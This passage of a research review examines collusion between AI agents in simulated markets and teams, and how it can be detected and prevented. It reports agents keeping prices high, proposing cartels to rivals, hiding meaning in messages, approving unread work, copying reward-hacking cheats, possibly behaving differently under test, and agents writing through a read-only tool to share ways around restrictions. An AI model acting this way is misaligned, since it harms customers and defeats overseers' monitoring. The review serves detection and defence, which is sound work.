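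Critics doubted that companies would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learning programs by the same standard, until each program's preferred choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changes its prices once an hour would need more than eleven years for that many rounds.

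The main evidence from a real market is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. As Keppo and colleagues summarise it, algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Better estimates of what drivers would pay don't easily explain this, because they should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. The result is consistent with tacit collusion, but it doesn't show how the prices rose. For example, neighbouring stations may have bought their software from the same supplier, whose design could have kept prices up without the programs learning anything about each other.

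### Language models in the same market

Language models remove the practical objection because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each seller an agent running on GPT-4 and told it in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent was given data from the last 100 rounds and could write notes to use in later rounds. Nothing in the instructions suggested colluding, avoiding price wars or punishing a competitor, and the agent wasn't told that its competitor was a computer.

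The market ran for 300 rounds, 21 times with each of two instructions. One instruction repeated that the agent should protect profit. The other encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions, but they were much higher with the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. When asked, the agents given the first instruction also said that lower prices sell more, so a lack of that information did not cause the difference.

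The same researchers repeated the profit-focused version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Over the last 50 rounds, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The researchers describe the result as about halfway to the monopoly price, which fits the median, but the average is about 70 per cent of the way.

Other experiments found similar effects outside this market. Fish and colleagues found that pairs of agents in repeated auctions often bid well below what the item was worth to them when their instructions stressed that lower bids are more profitable. When the instructions stressed winning, they bid roughly the full value. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the products between themselves. This leaves customers with less choice of seller for each product, even if the agents never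 match each other's prices.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

To establish tacit collusion, economists look in particular for a credible threat that makes cutting a price unprofitable. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two agents might charge too much if they haven't found a more profitable price, or if each wrongly estimates that a cut would reduce its profit.

Fish and colleagues found good evidence that the agents take the threat of a price war into account. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because those 239 were a tiny part of the more than 88,000 sentences the agents wrote, the researchers also tested whether thoughts of avoiding price wars affect prices. They went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the round.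 This raised the agent's price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small next to the 0.45 difference between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they come from changing one agent's plan for one round.

The evidence that agents carry out the threat is weaker. With the profit-focused instruction, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. The estimates imply that even if the first seller kept its price down permanently, the other would eventually cut by only about 2 cents. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and its competitor responded at that rate, the seller that cut would still earn about 39 a round by the market's formula, compared with 34 without the cut. The measured response is therefore too small to make cheating unprofitable, although a large cut may provoke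 a stronger reaction than this average suggests.

When an agent told to focus on profit competed with one told that lower prices sell more, both charged above the competitive price, but the second charged less and earned more. Profit-focused agents seem to overestimate the danger of a price war. This keeps prices high when both agents make the mistake, but an agent that makes it alone can lose profit to its rival.

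Some simple programs also reach high prices without taking their competitors into account. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven conventional learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price. But two copies of a program called UCB, which favours prices that have earned well or that it hasn't tried much, stayed near the highest price allowed, even though UCB cannot plan for a competitor's reaction. Customers pay the same whether prices are high because of the threat of retaliation or a learning failure, but high prices caused by a learning failure can disappear as soon as one seller installs better software.

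### Which differences bring prices down

Competing companies won't usually have identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied one thing at a time, using agents that ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, while short-sighted agents had one of 0, so they ignored the future.

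The researchers repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five runs for each condition, and then added an instruction to avoid collusion. The table shows average prices. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

| The two agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini told not to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
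| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.44 |

With DeepSeek-R1, a difference between the agents in patience or data removes more than half of the price rise. In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its competitor's prices settled at 1.60 and didn't respond when its competitor tried to raise prices. The competitor noticed this and undercut it at 1.55.

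The effect of patience depends on how strongly the instructions express it. When Fish and colleagues told agents only that profit is better earlier than later, the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents even wrote more often about price wars, perhaps because the instruction made them think about the future.

Coordination weakened most when the competing agents used different kinds of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek agent with a trained Q-learning program, and the two never settled on stable prices. Prices ended at 1.51 if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and at 1.58 if it was still learning. The DeepSeek agent kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its price and didn't respond.

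Model size made little difference to the price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one reached a price of 1.78, almost the same as two large agents, but took more than twice as long. The larger agent held its price fairly steady and the smaller one learned to follow. Both belonged to the same model family, so the test doesn't show what would happen if two shops used models from different developers. Testing such a pair would be more useful for learning whether rival systems collude.

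The results for GPT-5-mini are less reassuring than the word "fragility" suggests, because differences between the agents lowered the price only from far above the monopoly level to slightly above it. The prices also make little commercial sense. At a price of 2.31, so many customers would buy nothing that each seller would earn about 24 a round, barely more than the 22 it would earn by competing. The short-sighted agents made the opposite mistake, selling almost at cost when a price of 1.47 would have earned them far more. GPT-5-mini seems to have exaggerated whatever attitude its instructions suggested, which is a different problem from forming a skilful cartel.

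The instruction against collusion lowered prices, and in three of the four conditions they fell almost to cost. This would benefit customers, but sellers would have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check that it was still there.

### More than two sellers

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, since more of them can profit by cheating. Keppo and colleagues report that three DeepSeek agents agreed on an average price of 2.00, which was 36 per cent above the competitive level, and four agreed on 1.63, which was 11 per cent above it. Five agents never settled on a price, and the lowest price in their final round was 3 per cent above the competitive level.

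Those percentages all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases are about 46, 23 and 15 per cent. Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price for their market. Five agents failed to settle, but their prices still stayed above the competitive level. Adding sellers still reduces the price increase, but by less than the published percentages imply.

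Other experiments suggest that the number of sellers isn't decisive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and the market set the price. The larger firms held back production, which kept the price above the competitive level, while the smallest produced more and benefited from the higher price. The paper argues that this was intentional, because the market would have reached the competitive outcome within six steps if every firm had chosen its best response to the others. That shows the competitive outcome was easy to reach, but not that the agents understood this and chose to avoid it, and the experiment had only three runs.

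Bichler and colleagues ran one market with three identical agents and one with four. The price repeatedly collapsed and recovered in the three-agent market, while all the agents in the four-agent market settled at the highest allowed price from round 74 onwards. A single run of each can't establish a trend, but the results show that adding a seller doesn't guarantee lower prices.

### What an agent can see

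In their October 2026 study, Bichler and colleagues showed that the same kind of model can compete or keep prices high depending on how the seller connects it to the market, which changes how the earlier results should be read. They compared two ways of setting up an agent. In one, the agent chose a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including the competitor's. In the other, the agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it set a probability for each price, and the computer then drew prices at random from those probabilities.

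In the market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers, pairs of agents with full records kept prices high, and customers received 15 per cent of the total benefit from trade. Pairs with summaries moved close to the competitive price, and customers received 95 per cent.

The researchers then changed the set-up that led to high prices one part at a time, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no real difference, and neither did shortening the record. Hiding the competitor's prices roughly halved the position on the 0-to-1 scale, as did replacing the record with a summary. The complete alternative set-up lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, whose results varied widely, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

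This fits the finding that unequal data disrupts coordination, and helps explain why. An agent can hardly respond to a competitor's price that it doesn't know. When agents could see the full record, nearly all their notes discussed the competitor, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw only a summary of their own results, they mostly wrote about which prices had worked.

But hiding prices doesn't always help customers. In one run, an agent with the full record faced one that saw only its own sales and profits. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less, earning 71 per cent of the profit over the last 100 rounds. In this pattern, which Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest", one agent holds a high price while another takes customers just below it, and both prices stay above the competitive level.

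It is doubtful whether this counts as collusion. Both sellers may earn more than they would by competing, but they are also taking customers from each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning, and they don't claim that the high prices are stable in the economists' sense. Showing that would require checking whether an agent could earn more by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

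### Do stronger models compete harder?

The consultancy Keystone argues that better reasoning leads agents back to competitive prices. *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a post by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues on the firm's blog, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The team ran it eight times with each model, for 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices drifted down with both models. They reached the competitive level after 500 to 700 rounds with o3-mini, but took longer with GPT-4o and sometimes never reached it.

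GPT-4o is a poor test of the argument because it often failed to find the best price even when it had no competitor. The o3-mini result is more informative because the model quickly found the monopoly price when it was alone in the market. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that a smarter agent reacts faster to its competitor, so prices fall sooner.

Later results don't support a general rule about how reasoning affects prices. GPT-5.2 kept prices well above the competitive level with a high level of reasoning. When Bichler and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in their winner-takes-all market, two agents without reasoning almost always charged the maximum, 0.36. With a medium level of reasoning, the average price was 0.34 at the end of the run, and one agent earned 96 per cent of the profit. Reasoning made the agents compete harder for the profit, but the price stayed far above the competitive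 level of about 0.11. Again, the researchers ran each setting only once.

The number of rounds may explain part of the disagreement. The test of GPT-5.2 ended after 300 rounds, and in Keystone's test o3-mini's prices had not finished falling by then. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, which took about 195 rounds with two patient agents. Neither experiment would have detected a price collapse in round 400. Someone should run a current model for several thousand rounds. Until then, the evidence for lasting high prices is weaker than the number of papers suggests, although 300 rounds is almost a year for a shop that changes its prices daily.

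Funding doesn't easily explain the difference between the two findings. Programmes run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported Fish and colleagues, whose conclusion was less favourable to AI. Keystone's post doesn't name a funder.

### When competitors' agents can talk

In all these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices or output. Real agents may also have email or chat, which would let them collude explicitly. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending-machine business. Fish and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of models using available channels to collude, and warn that collusion might therefore be worse in real markets than in their own experiments.

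An offer like this is much clearer evidence of coordination than two similar prices, because nobody has to infer what the agent was trying to do. But the agent made it in a simulation, and one case can't show how often an agent would make such an offer or how long the others would honour it.

*Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey by Ghaemi, describes a 2025 experiment in which agents bid in auctions and could chat with each other. They quickly formed cartels and took turns winning with low bids. When a member broke the deal, the cartel punished it by returning to competitive bidding for a while. These punishments seem much closer to a human cartel's than the mild responses measured in the pricing market without communication. If this result holds up, communication may let agents enforce deals in a way they mostly don't without it.

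A post calling for a cartel appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but it is much weaker evidence. A person may have told the agent what to post, and the post doesn't show that any seller changed a price.

### From simulations to real markets

The simulations show that ordinary instructions to make money can be enough to keep prices high. They can't show how common this is, because nobody has established which set-ups companies use. Changing how much price history the agent sees and how its goal is phrased can move a simulated market most of the way from monopoly to competition, and a software supplier might make both choices without considering that effect.

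The simulated markets are also unusually easy to coordinate in. Costs don't change, no new seller enters, and both sellers usually run the same model. A real shop may sell thousands of products, and its staff may override the agent. Other features of the experiments make coordination harder, since the agents have no shared history and can't communicate. A real pair might have years of shared history and might use the same pricing service.

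Sellers' incentives don't clearly favour higher or lower prices either. When Bichler and colleagues set agents that saw only summaries against conventional learning programs, the agents earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting. A company could therefore adopt an AI agent because it competes well, and customers would benefit at first. Once its competitors also have agents, prices depend on the set-up the companies choose. Two agents with full price records might stop undercutting each other, while two with summaries might keep prices low.

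Companies have started using generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This could reflect collusion, but better demand forecasts or charging different customers different prices would have the same effect. Growing firms may also be more likely to buy the software.

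Researchers could make a better comparison, modelled on the petrol-station study, between local markets where one seller has adopted a language-model agent and similar markets where all sellers have. If margins rose only in the second group, researchers could check what happened after one seller cut its price. A lasting response from the other sellers that wiped out the gain from the cut would be good evidence of tacit collusion. However, Keppo and colleagues point out that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for there to be enough public data for such a study.

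## How collusion between AI agents can be detected

An investigator who suspects collusion can examine the agents' actions, their messages or the activity inside the models. Each kind of evidence can reveal collusion that the others miss, but some of this evidence is much harder to get when the agents have different owners.

### Measuring who gains and who loses

*Colosseum*, which added secret channels to teams of agents, measures collusion from the agents' actions alone. In its tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, a formula sets each agent's reward, and the team is supposed to maximize the total. Because the formula is known, researchers can calculate what each agent would have earned by choosing differently.

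An agent's *regret* is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive number means the suspects came closer, on average, than the others to the best result open to them.

In an invented example, four agents, A, B, C and D, choose jobs from a list. A and B privately agree to keep the jobs that pay them best, and mislead C and D about which jobs are still available.

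| Agent | Reward under the team's best plan | Actual reward | Best it could have done alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The team earns 18 instead of 24. C and D have an average regret of 2 and the suspects have none, so the coalition advantage is 2. The researchers compare this number with the advantage in the same task run without a private channel. If it is also 2 there, A and B were probably just lucky with their jobs.

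The team's loss and the coalition advantage help detect different kinds of collusion. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told some coalitions to enrich themselves without lowering the team's total. When such a coalition included the agent that controls supplies, the team did about as well as normal, but the coalition usually had an advantage. The researchers told other coalitions to do damage even at their own expense. This damage showed up in the team's loss, but the coalitions would tend to be harder to detect by their coalition advantage because they sacrificed their own results.

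### Agents that talked about colluding but didn't do it

The main test covered 19 models. The researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents without mentioning collusion. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise their joint reward. An AI judge read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Compared with no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
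|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of an effect, because about half would show some rise by chance even if the channel made no difference. With the channel alone, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect. The judge's score, however, rose by an average of 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

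The channel therefore changed how the agents talked more reliably than what they did. The researchers use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then mostly choose other actions. Colluding agents running on Kimi K2 did this even when the researchers let them choose first, passing over actions that would have benefited them more. GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception, since its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 across 50 pairs of runs. But the researchers picked it for the longer test because it had already shown a large rise, and they call the result exploratory.

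To use this method in a real investigation, an operator needs a list of suspects and a formula for each agent's reward. An operator with 50 agents and no suspects would have 1,225 pairs to check, and some would show a large advantage by chance.

### Screens and certificates for pricing agents

Competition authorities rarely have such a formula, but they do have price data. A *statistical screen* searches market data for patterns that competition doesn't easily explain, such as prices that stay the same while costs change. It requires no access to the agents and can detect both tacit and explicit collusion.

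*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026) objects that high prices and stable market shares often have innocent causes. An authority that relies on them may punish lawful behaviour or, if it is cautious, do nothing. Also, nobody can measure exactly how far a price is above the competitive level, because nobody knows exactly how customers would respond to other prices.

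One proposal is to test agents before deployment in simulated markets where the competitive price is known. Authorities would assume that a reasoning agent will collude, and a company would need a certificate showing otherwise before letting the agent make market decisions. The certificate would depend on the agent's prices and profits, not on its instructions or reasoning.

Their experiments show why a certificate can't rest on profits alone. In the usual market with two sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47, they told agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit. The average price was 1.67, and profits were 44 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the instructions also said to avoid collusion, profits fell to 19 per cent on the same scale, but the average price rose to 1.90. The agents had priced so badly that both the sellers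 and their customers were worse off. A certificate would therefore also require prices close to the competitive level.

Testers would keep their tests off the internet and change them often, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. They would test each agent against copies of itself, against programs known to collude, and against programs known to compete. An agent's certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and adding to those instructions or retraining the model would void it.

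This last rule would be hard to enforce. Prices depend on the data the agent sees as well as its instructions, so a certificate would have to fix both, and someone would have to check that the seller hadn't changed either. Riemer and colleagues say that designing a full certificate is beyond the scope of their paper. Their evidence that reasoning agents collude by default comes mainly from one small model, and the newer GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions against collusion.

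An agent might also compete only while it is being tested. Riemer and colleagues compare this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test.

### Reading the messages

Agents' messages can reveal a plan to collude before they act on it. *Colosseum* checked its AI judge by having three people rate the same 36 conversations. The judge matched their consensus on whether collusion had occurred about as well as an individual person did. The people agreed less about whether agents had tried to manipulate others, so the correct answer to that question is less clear.

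A model that reads agents' private messages can also disrupt collusion by reporting it. In another test, the researchers told pairs of agents to collude and had GPT-5.4 mini read their private channel and report any collusive messages to the whole team. Across 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. These agents had no apparent reason to hide their plans from the model, which made the collusion easier to detect.

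Collusion sometimes leaves almost no trace in what agents write. Rose and colleagues repeated the experiment in which agents approve each other's work without seeing the full log. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 5 found only 2 rounds in which the agents' written explanations mentioned it. The researchers don't know how much of this was deliberate and how much was poor judgement. Agents can also sometimes hide their meaning in innocent-looking messages. In a card game designed to test this, a Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples of collusion from a different task.

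Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Riemer and colleagues tested how much this reasoning reveals by altering the internal activity of the small DeepSeek model as it ran. The changes raised profits from 1 per cent to 78 per cent of the way to the monopoly level, but none of seven AI judges could track the rise by reading the model's reasoning.

The result shows that a model's reasoning can fail to match the prices it sets, but the researchers caused the mismatch by tampering with the model. In the earlier experiments with GPT-4, adding a sentence about price wars to an agent's plan changed the price it set. An overseer can learn something from written reasoning, but shouldn't take innocent-looking reasoning as proof that an agent isn't colluding.

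### Comparing the activity inside several models

Rose and colleagues look instead at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They created 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a choice in a field such as medicine or finance. In the collusive version of each, two members have instructions to steer the vote to a worse option and can plan privately. The researchers used the activations to train a *probe*, a simple program that scores how closely an agent's internal state resembles a colluder's.

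Collusion involves a group, so the researchers then combine the four scores. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two. If the scores are 9, 7, 2 and 2, the gap is 6. If all four agents score 8, perhaps because the topic sets off the probe, the highest score still suggests collusion but the gap is zero. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

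The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen collusive run above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Test | Best method for each model |
|---|---|
| Committees like those used in training | 100% on all four models |
| The card game with hidden meanings | 99–100% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, such as code review and stock trading | 72–93% |
| Approving unread work, with no instruction to collude | 73% on the one model tested |

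An investigator wouldn't know in advance which method works best. On one of the unfamiliar software tasks, taking the highest score from Qwen3-32B gave 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing, while using the gap between the scores gave 73 per cent. Collusion is also harder to detect in larger groups. When the two colluders were among eight agents instead of four, the best result for Qwen3-32B on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 88 to 64 per cent.

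The most worrying result is that three of the five methods did no better than guessing when the agents had no secret orders. In training, the colluders had secret orders and the honest agents didn't, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise an agent with secret orders. Pricing agents that drift into high prices would have no secret orders either, so these methods may miss them.

Colluders that know about the probe may be harder to catch. Rose and colleagues cite a later study in which the agents knew they were being watched. The probes still ranked the runs well, but could miss far more of the collusion at a fixed alarm threshold.

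### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 interactions is collusive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 interactions, it would flag 90 of the 100 collusive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be correct.

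The probes do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38 per cent of collusive runs when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of honest ones. If 1 in 1,000 interactions were collusive, fewer than 4 per cent of those it flagged would involve collusion.

If 1 in 10 interactions were collusive, about 91 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the real rate, and it probably varies a lot. Two pricing agents that run on the same model and see each other's full price history may collude much more often than two agents that meet once.

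A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one with the same error rates but independent errors examines the 1,089 flagged interactions. It would confirm 81 of the 90 collusive ones and about 10 of the 999 honest ones, so 89 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the two detectors together would miss 19 of the 100 collusive interactions instead of 10. Two models that read the same log would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to combine a log with price data. Rose and colleagues also suggest collecting evidence over many interactions before raising an alarm, but they haven't tested this on a large scale.

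### Access when the agents belong to competitors

The probes need activations from every agent in the group. A company can get them for its own agents if it runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can get them for the models it hosts, and outside safety testers may get them before a model is released.

Two competing shops usually couldn't pool their agents' activations to check for collusion. If each rents a closed model, only the model's developer can see the activations. A shop that did have the data would hesitate to share it with a competitor, because it could reveal how the shop sets its prices. Pooling the data could also give the shops the information a cartel needs.

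In each of their tests, Rose and colleagues compared agents running on the same model. Comparing agents that run on different models is harder because the models represent information differently, so their activations aren't directly comparable. Separate probes could score each agent, but researchers would have to put the two sets of scores on a common scale and show that the comparison still works.

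A developer that supplies both shops is in a better position because it could run the same probe on both agents. But it would have to know that the two customers compete, have permission to inspect their data, and be willing to investigate companies that pay it.

Prices and messages can both be evidence of collusion. Anyone can record public prices, and if the agents write to each other, each operator can keep a copy of the conversation. A single operator willing to read its copy can then expose an explicit deal. If the collusion is tacit, an outsider may have only the prices.

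## What developers and operators can do to prevent collusion

People have long experience of preventing collusion among themselves. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people have used into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents.

| Method | Used on people | Proposed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans on bidding, prison | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion from a market |
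| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Rewards for the first agent to report, or agents whose only job is to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening of bids and prices | Complete logs, overseer agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Limited messages, delayed or partial data, a changing mix of agents |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate teams to run and oversee the agents, gradual release, an off switch |

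Penalties for collusion are harder to apply to AI agents than to people, because it is harder to establish who is responsible and whether an agent has colluded before. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to particular managers. But if two agents end up charging high prices, the cause might be a developer's training, an operator's instructions or the other agent's behaviour, and a penalty could easily fall on the wrong party. Agents are also easy to copy and alter. A company whose "Model A" has been banned could change 1 per cent of the model's parameters and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record.

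Developers and operators can also struggle to tell useful cooperation from collusion. Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and in a new kind of market nobody knows what normal competition looks like. A strict rule would therefore punish some useful cooperation, while a loose one would miss some cartels.

Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments, but others have tested several of these measures. Each measure removes one of four things colluders need: a channel, a motive, a lasting partnership, or the expectation of getting away with it.

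### Closing the channels

An operator can block messages between its own agents without outside permission, but making sure they have no other channel is harder. *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes an incident in June 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write through their reading tool and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, which they used to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. An operator therefore has to check what each tool can do, whatever its intended purpose.

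Agents can also influence each other through shared records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the team's record, nearly all labelled as rejected. Of the 172 agents that saw them, 59 (34 per cent) also cheated. In another experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time.

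Removing a rejected cheat from the record would probably be safer than labeling it, although Vaid didn't test this directly. Teammates would also lose information about what went wrong. Copying a cheat shows how a whole team can come to repeat one agent's bad solution, though it isn't the same as agreeing to collude.

Competing sellers can often collude without a private channel, by responding to each other's prices. To prevent this, Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, delayed or averaged market data, and changing pseudonyms, so that agents can't recognise old partners. A marketplace could impose these rules on everyone. They suit auctions better than shops, because a shop has to show its prices to customers, and competitors' agents can see them too. A seller could instead hide competitors' prices from its own agent, which lowered prices in simulations by Bichler and colleagues. The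 seller wouldn't need anyone's agreement to do this, but it would give up information that helps it earn more.

Closing the channels between agents stops them from planning a cartel in writing, but it also makes oversight harder, because agents can't warn each other about a cartel and investigators have fewer messages to read.

### Removing the motive

In the experiments where agents approved each other's work without reading the full log, collusion began because approval usually earned more points. An operator might try to fix this by penalising agents that approve faulty work, but Luo and colleagues show that the right penalty is hard to set.

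Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty of λ if it accepts faulty work. It hasn't seen the log, and its partner's work is correct with probability *p*. Accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*. Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The extra penalty must be above about 11 points if the partner is right 87 per cent of the time, and above 36 if the partner is right 95 per cent of the time. A more accurate partner makes fewer mistakes, so the penalty for each one must be larger to keep the reviewer honest.

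Their method, PROVE, avoids this by rewarding agents during training for having the evidence. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work turns out to be good, so an agent gains nothing by guessing, however reliable its partner is. A simple program compares the messages with the original log, so an agent can't just claim to have received it.

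Luo and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, on 192 interactions of six rounds each. They then tested it on ten new sequences of ten rounds. The share of rounds with collusion fell from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. The agents completed 86.5 per cent of their own tasks correctly, compared with 87 per cent before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PROVE also rewards agents for doing their own tasks correctly, and a version of the model trained without that reward got worse at those tasks.

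When the complete log arrived, the trained agents accepted the work in 92 per cent of cases, the same rate as the untrained agents, so the training hadn't simply taught them to reject everything.

Only one of the two agents needs the training, so an operator could protect its own reviewer without the agreement of the other agent's owner. A trained agent working with an untrained one accepted work without reading it in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in its place. But the untrained partner wasn't trying to corrupt the trained agent, as a hostile competitor's agent might.

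The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as "Approve code only after it passes the tests." A program can't check "Don't keep prices too high", because no document can prove that a price is competitive. In a 2024 simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, pricing programs lost points for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero when the penalty was large enough. However, a seller has little reason to add that penalty to its own agent.

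Even where the method works, it can leave an operator with very little approved work. While the logs were too long to send, the trained agents followed the rule and rejected nearly everything, although most of the work was good. Letting the agents send complete logs is a better fix for this case, since Cahyono's colluding pairs then went back to checking properly without any new training or penalties. Before blaming the agents, an operator should make sure that they can follow the rules and still do their jobs.

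Penalties that start after collusion has formed are less reliable. Cahyono took 10 points from agents each time they accepted work without reading it, the same number they earned for a correct verdict. Unexplained penalties made no clear difference. When he added an audit message that named the violation, the share of rounds with collusion fell from 83 to 19 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, but only from 100 to 82 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It fell to 86 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with only 15 pairs, that drop could be due to chance.

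Developers also need to test how a model behaves in a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In Vaid's team experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat.

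### Breaking up a partnership

An operator that finds two agents colluding might replace one of them. In Cahyono's experiments, this ended the pair's collusion if the reward had also stopped, because the new agent refused to accept unread work. But the remaining agent still accepted unread work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini.

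If the reward continued, collusion could be more likely to return when one agent was replaced than when both were. With GPT-6 Luna, collusion was established again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one old agent, but in 2 of 15 runs with two new ones. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs returned to collusion every time in both cases.

Wiping both agents' memories worked for all three models, as long as the reward had stopped. Cahyono also tried deleting only part of the memory. The table shows the share of later rounds in which the agents colluded after he stopped the reward without telling them.

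| What he deleted | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the messages stopped one model from colluding but had no effect on another. An operator that doesn't know where its agents' habit of colluding is stored would therefore have to delete everything, including what the agents had learned about the job.

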